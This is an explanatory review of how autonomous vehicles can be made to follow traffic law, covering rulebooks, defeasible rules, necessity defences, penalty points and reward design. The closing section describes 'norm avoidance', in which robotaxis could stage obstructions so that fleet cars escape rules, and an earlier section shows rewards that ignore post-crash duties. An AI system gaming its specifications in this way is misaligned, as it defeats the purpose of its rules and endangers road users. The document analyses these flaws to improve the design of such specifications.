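*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) compared a rulebook with human judgement. Its benchmark sorts 19 rules into groups so that developers can rank whole groups, because 19 separate rules allow more than $10^{35}$ different orders. Rules critical to safety, such as those against collisions, come first, followed in order by rules about using the road correctly, keeping a distance, behaving predictably and taking precautions.

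The human judgements came from an existing dataset of 92 scenes, each with several possible trajectories. People had compared the trajectories in pairs and chosen the better one. The rulebook agreed with the majority on 80.9% of the pairs. An earlier rulebook reached 78.4%, and a random forest, a statistical model trained on the judgements, reached 82.3%. A typical participant agreed with the majority on only about 84% of pairs, so perfect agreement is not a realistic target.

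The dataset did not allow progress and comfort to be included in this comparison, so the result does not show whether people would want the car to keep waiting behind the van.

People seemed to change their priorities with the situation. When Chang and colleagues let a program reorder the rule groups separately for each scene, with critical safety rules fixed at the top, agreement with people's judgements rose to 86%. Some increase was inevitable, because the program kept a new order only if it agreed better with those judgements. A more informative result came from a scene in which several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The rulebook has the car change lanes to restore the distance, but most people preferred it to stay on course, apparently because the pedestrians had closed the gap. Chang and colleagues suggest that rulebooks should distinguish violations the car causes from those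 others cause, which would extend fault-based ranking from crashes to near misses.

The benchmark also tests driving systems and reduces their rule violations to a single number. Each rule has a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules ranked below it, and the error for a drive is the sum of the weights of the rules the system broke. With four fully ranked rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule is worse than breaking the other three together. But the benchmark also averages the errors over many drives. A system that breaks only the top rule, on one drive in ten, averages 0.8 and looks better than one that breaks only the lowest rule on every drive and averages 1. A regulator who wants the priorities to hold across a fleet has to compare how often each rule was broken, starting with the top rule.

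### Who sets the priorities

Censi and colleagues think that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. They would leave the other priorities to manufacturers. They consider the ranking of the groups of rules open to discussion, except that human safety must come first.

The German road traffic act makes a start by putting human life first. If a regulator's rulebook contained only that priority, one company's car could wait behind a broken-down van while another's drove round it. Such differences may not matter when only comfort is at stake, but other drivers and the police need to know which traffic rules an autonomous vehicle will break and when.

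Human judgements can help to set priorities, but a majority of survey participants has no authority to change the law. Chang and colleagues let users reorder the groups of rules for particular circumstances, such as putting progress above road rules for an ambulance on duty. With that order, an ordinary car could break road rules because its passenger was in a hurry.

Even when priorities are fixed, whoever defines the measures still has a lot of power. Censi and colleagues suggest that a car could learn the minimum distance from obstacles from local driving data, and argue that safety would not suffer because the safety rules rank higher. That holds only if the minimum distance does not itself affect safety. In a town where drivers habitually pass within centimetres of pedestrians, a car that learned its minimum distance from them would record no violation in case P, however high the distance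 rule ranked.

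## When breaking a traffic rule is justified

If a rulebook ranks the rule against staying blocked above the lane-keeping rule, the car crosses the solid line in case L, and the crossing counts as a violation of the lane-keeping rule. A swerve around a child also counts as a violation of a lower-ranked rule, although hardly anyone would call it wrong. The ranking determines which rule the car breaks, but not whether breaking it is wrong. To decide that, lawyers distinguish exceptions, justifications and excuses. Developers also have to deal with customary breaches, which nearly everyone tolerates.

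### Exception, justification, excuse and custom

An exception is part of the rule. Dutch drivers must keep as far right as possible, except in a traffic jam on a motorway, so a driver in the left lane of such a jam has not broken the rule and needs no defence. Prakken, in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), uses this rule in a case study of Dutch law that also illustrates the other three categories.

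A driver with a justification still breaks the rule, but for a reason that the law accepts, usually necessity. For example, Dutch law allows a driver to go through a red light to get an injured person to hospital quickly, if it is safe to do so.

An excuse spares someone the penalty for an act that is still wrong. Prakken describes a driver who swerved left at night because a roe deer ran out of the forest, and crashed into another car. The Dutch Supreme Court held that nobody could expect the driver to accept a real risk of serious injury rather than swerve. This reasoning fits an excuse because it concerns what people can demand of someone in danger, and it does not make hitting the other car the right choice.

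Some breaches are customary, such as driving slightly over the speed limit in a queue of cars that are all doing the same. Prakken's other example, which is close to case L, is passing a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden but nothing is coming. Both are illegal but socially acceptable, and a driver who does get a ticket has no defence.

Case L can fall into any of the four categories, depending on facts that do not show on a map of the car's path.

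| Category | Rule broken? | Act wrong? | Version of case L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | No | No | The van is parked, and the courts let drivers pass a stationary obstacle |
| Justification | Yes | No | A passenger has stopped breathing and the hospital is just ahead |
| Excuse | Yes | Yes, but no penalty | A fault that no careful manufacturer could have found hides the line from the car |
| Custom | Yes | Yes, but rarely punished | The van is waiting in a queue, and local drivers always go round |

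German courts allow drivers to pass a parked van, although the written rule does not mention this. The permission works like an exception to the rule because it applies to every driver and does not require an emergency.

Developers can build exceptions and justifications into a car because both describe things a driver may rightly do. Excuses make poor instructions, because fear and surprise may excuse a driver who swerves into another car, but an engineer who programs the same swerve months in advance acts under neither. Custom is the hardest category, because an autonomous vehicle must deliberately break the law to follow it and obstructs other drivers if it doesn't.

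### Rules that other rules can defeat

A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. The solid-line rule, with an exception for an obstruction, takes three such rules:

1. If the line is solid, the car must not cross it.
2. If a stationary obstacle blocks the lane and the oncoming lane is clear, the car may cross.
3. If the obstacle is a vehicle waiting in traffic, the car must not cross.

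The second rule defeats the first, and the third defeats the second. If a car has detected only that a van is blocking its lane, it may therefore cross. If it then detects that the van is in a queue, it may no longer cross. In ordinary logic, new information never cancels a conclusion that already follows, so programs that use defeasible rules need a different kind, called nonmonotonic logic.

A defeated rule does not apply, so a car that passes a parked van commits no violation. In a rulebook, the same car violates a lower-priority rule to satisfy a higher-priority one. The two approaches can produce identical driving but give different counts of the offences a fleet has committed.

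Developers can also write the priorities into the rules as explicit exceptions:

$$\text{solid line} \land \lnot\,\text{exception} \Rightarrow \text{must not cross}$$

$$\text{obstacle} \land \text{oncoming lane clear} \land \lnot\,\text{waiting in traffic} \Rightarrow \text{exception}$$

Prakken shows how to do this for the Dutch rule on keeping right. The traffic-jam rule and a police officer's signal to leave the right-hand lane both become exceptions to it. The officer's signal also becomes an exception to the traffic-jam rule, because officers' instructions take priority over everything else. A program can do this conversion automatically, and engineers can then trace a behaviour, such as choosing the fastest lane in a jam, to a particular clause.

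The conversion does not specify what the car should do when it lacks information. Logic programs commonly treat a statement as false if they cannot prove it. A car that cannot tell why the van has stopped would then conclude that the van is not waiting in traffic, and cross. If the developer replaces "not waiting in traffic" with "parked", the same car cannot prove this condition, so it waits. Both versions work correctly when the car knows why the van has stopped, so a developer who tests only those cases will not notice the difference.

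### Three ways to make a car obey

Prakken compares three ways to make a vehicle follow traffic law. In the first, which he calls regimentation, engineers design the system so that it cannot misbehave, and check this before it goes on the road. In the second, the vehicle reasons about the law as it drives. In the third, it learns lawful behaviour from many examples, without explicit knowledge of the law.

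Regimentation becomes less useful as traffic becomes harder to predict. Training handles variety better but does not guarantee lawful behaviour. Prakken argues that all three approaches still need a formal version of the traffic code, at least to test the vehicle's behaviour, because whether an action is lawful depends on how several rules interact.

A formal code can handle listed exceptions but not unforeseen ones. Dutch law also has a very general exception, Article 5 of the road traffic act, which forbids causing danger or impeding traffic and overrides any specific rule when following it would do either. A program cannot apply this article unless it can recognise danger. Court decisions offer little help, because a system that learns from them would need many consistent cases decided on the same few factors, and the Dutch cases on liability for accidents are too varied. Prakken therefore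 recommends that government and industry, perhaps with insurers, agree on standards that translate the law's vague terms into specific behaviour.

He also thinks that legal rules should guide an autonomous vehicle but not fully govern it, because social convention and common sense sometimes override them. That would allow custom as a reason to break the law, but he does not say who decides which customs count.

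### The Highway Code as a program

Disobeying a "MUST" rule in Britain's Highway Code is an offence. Most of the Code's other rules give advice on good driving, often with the word "should", and courts may take them into account. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2024) translates the rules on junctions into Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can convert into the programming language Prolog, so that people and vehicles can use the same text. In the paper's simulation, monitors record possible violations and a separate program, the validator, determines which deserve punishment.

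*A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sartor and Wyner, 2025) develops the system further. Rule 171 requires drivers to stop before the line at a stop sign with a solid white line across the road. In the paper's version, a vehicle must do so unless "there is an exception for the vehicle". Emergency vehicles have an exception, and so does any vehicle with a justification, which can be any goal the vehicle asserts.

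A detector, such as a speed camera, reports what the vehicle did but not why. The vehicle sends its view of the scene and a record of its reasoning to the validator, which acts roughly like a court. The validator has the same rules, and it either imposes a penalty or accepts that the circumstances mitigated the violation.

The published rules accept too many justifications. Being in a hurry counts as one, so a vehicle that is late satisfies the exception to rule 171 just as one carrying a dying passenger does. Whether breaking a rule is justified should depend on how good the reason is, but the vehicle's part of the program checks only that a reason exists. That leaves the validator to weigh the reasons, and Sartor and Wyner have not yet worked out how it should do so. They describe this part of the system as a proof of concept.

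Penalties are another check on rule-breaking. Each vehicle has a supply of tokens and may break a rule only if it has enough to pay the penalty. In an example with invented values, a vehicle with 12 tokens and a risk level of 0.4 pays 3 tokens for a violation. It loses a quarter of its tokens, and its risk level also falls by a quarter, to 0.3. After three more such violations, both are zero. Until then, the vehicle can still run a stop sign for no good reason if it has enough tokens.

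### Ranking illegal plans by penalty

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, consider a vehicle that cannot reach an important goal without breaking rules and has to choose the least bad plan. An earlier system from the same research group took the shortest plan in an emergency, however many rules it broke. Tummala and Inclezan instead give each violation between 1 and 3 points. Rolling through a stop sign gets 2 points, and running a red light gets 3. Speeding gets more points the further the vehicle is over the limit, up to 3 for 20 mph or more.

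The program calculates each plan's total points and travel time. Normally, it chooses the plan with the fewest points and uses travel time only to break ties. In an emergency, it chooses the fastest plan and uses points only to break ties.

| Mode | Penalty points | Time units | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 67 | Goes the long way and stops for a school bus |
| Emergency | 15 | 30 | Enters a closed street and drives at up to 85 mph |

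This partly brings back a scalar, because the points for violations are added into one total. Points and time stay separate, as in a lexicographic order, so no exchange rate connects them. The total does set exchange rates among violations, so three rolling stops count the same as two red lights. Because the scale stops at 3 points, driving at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone adds no more points than driving at 65. The program also treats the two speeds as equally fast, so nothing in it favors the slower one.

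Adding up points for violations would also let minor violations outweigh danger to people. Tummala and Inclezan therefore exclude the rules about pedestrians and stopped school buses from the sum and make them hard limits that apply even in an emergency. In one test, the vehicle drives at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone, stops for crossing pedestrians, and then continues at 45 mph in a 15 mph zone. The simplified model ignores braking distances and assumes the vehicle detects every pedestrian, so the hard limits protect only people the vehicle has already detected.

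Whoever controls the vehicle also has to tell the program that there is an emergency by setting the mode. Once that mode is set, saving any amount of time outweighs any number of points. The framework compares illegal plans but does not determine whether an illegal plan is justified.

### The traffic code and the duty of care

American law answers that question with the necessity defence. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, an article in the *Journal of Law and Mobility*, use Florida's version, which has six conditions:

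- The driver reasonably believed that there was an emergency and had not caused it intentionally.
- The emergency threatened significant harm to the driver or someone else.
- The threat was real and imminent.
- The driver had no reasonable way to avoid it without breaking the law.
- The driver broke the law in order to avoid it.
- The harm avoided outweighs the harm caused.

Suppose a child runs out from behind a van on an empty road, and a car crosses a solid line to avoid hitting the child. This meets all six conditions if braking alone would not have been enough. Crossing the line because the passengers are late fails most of them.

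D'Amato and colleagues build a driving specification from this defence. The car must always meet its duty of care to everyone, which is the general legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm other road users. Avoiding harm ranks second and the traffic code third. The car may break the code only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, and only if no lawful manoeuvre would do so and it does not breach its duty of care to anybody else.

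One approach to making this usable in a planner is to draw three zones around the car. Anyone who enters the outermost zone may force the car to brake uncomfortably. The middle zone marks the minimum distance that the duty of care requires. The innermost zone is little more than the car's outline, and a collision is imminent if the planner predicts that someone will enter it.

Whether the car may break the law depends on which of the two inner zones the pedestrian is in. If the pedestrian in the street scene drifts to within half a metre but the planner predicts no contact, the car has to slow down or move over within its lane, even if the road is empty and crossing the line would restore the distance. The car may cross the line once the planner predicts a collision that the car cannot lawfully avoid, provided it can return to lawful driving or reach a safe stop by the end of the manoeuvre.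 If there is oncoming traffic, the car has to stay in its lane and brake, because crossing would endanger someone uninvolved in the emergency.

How the car should handle an ordinary obstruction depends on the wording of the local code. Some codes forbid drivers to enter the oncoming lane except to avoid a "hazard or obstruction". D'Amato and colleagues would let the car treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and pass it when this is reasonably safe. If the code has no such exception, the car waits, and a manufacturer that thinks the rule is pointless should raise it with the regulator. The same applies to speeding, which is not excused by being common among human drivers.

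This is stricter than the view Gerdes, who co-wrote the article, took with Thornton seven years earlier, when they suggested treating traffic laws as costs. The article rejects weighing the code against other goals, partly because a legislature that changes a speed limit should be able to count on cars to follow it.

The proposal treats every collision alike, whatever its severity, and forbids the car to cause a second collision in order to avoid the first. This avoids comparing one person's injuries with another's, but taken literally, it would also stop the car from scraping an empty parked van to save a pedestrian's life. The German road traffic act, which puts human life first, would require the car to scrape the van. An exception for collisions that damage only property would remove this conflict.

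### Who decides that it was necessary?

Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, are less confident that existing law is enough. They studied responses to a public consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which asked when an automated vehicle should be allowed to speed or mount the pavement. Driving on a footpath is an offence under section 34 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, but drivers have a defence if they did it to save a life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency.

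Most respondents would let a vehicle mount the pavement to avoid a collision, as a last resort. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. Some accepted briefly exceeding the speed limit to finish overtaking before oncoming traffic arrived. Others replied that a vehicle should not start overtaking if it would need to speed to do so safely.

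Reed and colleagues conclude that neither a list written in advance nor a set of training examples can cover every emergency. They want governments, with advice from citizens, to define an "ethical goal function" that assigns a value to each course of action. The vehicle would then choose the action with the highest value, even if that action broke a traffic rule. The value could depend on who acts and how, as well as on the outcome, but the vehicle would still maximise a single quantity. It would therefore still trade one consideration against another, at rates set by elected legislators instead of engineers.

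One objection to letting manufacturers decide when breaking a rule is necessary is that a company that profits from quick trips will find it necessary often. Some respondents to the consultation had a similar fear about speeding, that any tolerance would become the real speed limit. The exception in Sartor and Wyner's program shows how easily this could happen, because it accepts any reason.

A necessity exception leaves little room for abuse if it is properly defined. Saving time never justifies a violation, because a delay threatens no imminent harm. An autonomous vehicle records what it detected and which alternatives it evaluated, so investigators can check a claim of necessity more thoroughly than if they had to rely on a human driver's memory. Regulators could require companies to report every violation the companies consider necessary, and investigate any fleet that reports far more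 than others.

This works against dishonest claims but less well against honest mistakes. Suppose a car faces a real unavoidable collision once in a million kilometres, and its software wrongly predicts one once in 10,000 kilometres. Then about 100 of every 101 violations the car commits to avoid a predicted collision are unnecessary, although its records support every one. Investigators would have to compare the predictions with what happened, and a regulator would have to limit how often the predictions may be wrong.

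### Duties that arise after a breach

Some duties apply only to a driver who has already done something wrong or been involved in an accident. Logicians call a duty that arises when another is breached a contrary-to-duty obligation. For example, the duty to stop and help someone you have hit arises when you breach the duty not to hit anyone. Section 34 of the German traffic regulations requires anyone involved in an accident to stop at once, secure the traffic, find out what the consequences are and help the injured. Drivers must pull aside immediately only if the damage is slight.

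A specification that describes only perfect driving cannot contain these duties, because a perfect driver never hits anyone. Many reward functions leave them out for a more practical reason. The Tartu reward ends a drive after a collision if the collision weight is at least 0.5, and CaRL always ends it. If the collision happens at step $k$, the return is:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

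This sum leaves out everything the car does after step $k$. Suppose two policies drive identically until they hit someone, and then one stops and calls an ambulance while the other drives away. Their expected returns are equal, so training does not favor the first. Raising the collision penalty does not help, because it lowers both returns by the same amount. The trained policy will still act after a real collision, but its action will be based on what it learned about ordinary driving.

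Developers have good reason to end a simulated drive at a collision, because a car that kept driving could make up for the penalty by reaching more waypoints. To teach a car its duties after a collision, they would have to continue the simulation, stop rewarding progress and include the collision in the state so that the policy can respond to it. They should then penalise failing to help instead of rewarding help. If a car lost 10 points for hitting someone and earned 12 for helping, it would gain 2 points by hitting someone and then calling an ambulance.

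### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her at about 19 mph and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, reconstructed these events in a report that Cruise published in January 2024. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond by pulling out of traffic instead of staying where it was. One camera showed the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

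Cruise's car therefore had instructions for what to do after a collision, but they failed because the car acted on a guess about the collision before establishing whether anyone was hurt. Pulling over protects other traffic and is sensible after a scrape. The German rule allows it only when the damage is slight, which a driver can judge only by checking.

The error resembles the earlier one, in which a car cannot determine why a van has stopped. The software had no pedestrian on record, and the car moved as if there were none. A safer rule would keep the car still until it, or a person assisting it remotely, had confirmed that nobody was underneath or close by. The year before, D'Amato and colleagues had similarly proposed that a car that loses track of its surroundings when a collision is imminent should assume the hazard is still there, even if it can no longer locate it. This would have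 helped only if the software had detected that it had lost track of the pedestrian.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a collision like this one. The company also had duties after the crash, but its first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. A year later, it admitted to filing a false report to influence the investigation.

### Teaching a learner when a rule applies

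Norm-guided reinforcement learning can, at least in principle, represent duties that apply once a rule has been broken. The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a system of this kind by Neufeld.

In Neufeld's system, the simulator labels each situation with facts, and rules translate these facts into legal terms. For example, touching a person counts as a collision. The learner tries to complete its task but prioritizes avoiding violations. A norm can have a condition, so a developer can write the duty to stop after a collision as $O(\text{stop} \mid \text{collision})$, where $O$ means "obligatory".

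If every violation counts as 1, avoiding the pedestrian scores 0, hitting her and stopping scores 1, and hitting her and driving on scores 2. This is the right order, provided the simulation continues after the collision. But one of Alcaraz's example norms forbids stopping on the road. If that norm still applies after a collision, hitting her and stopping also scores 2, and the goal of finishing the trip breaks the tie in favour of driving on. To prevent this, the collision has to defeat the norm against stopping.

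Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, decides in each situation whether a norm has been defeated. Programs representing different parties, such as the user, the police and the manufacturer, supply arguments for and against applying the norm, and the learner receives the resulting judgement during training. The system addresses a weakness of Neufeld's system, which needs experts to specify all the norms beforehand and works poorly when some violation is unavoidable. Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO on a simulated taxi.

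A learning system can also exploit exceptions. Alcaraz uses the term "norm avoidance" for creating the circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. On the street with the solid line, one robotaxi could stop at the kerb and become the obstacle that allows another from the same company to cross. Neither would violate the solid-line rule as written, so a count of violations would stay at zero. Florida's necessity defence excludes drivers who intentionally caused the emergency, and a specification could likewise refuse an exception to any car whose own fleet created the obstruction.
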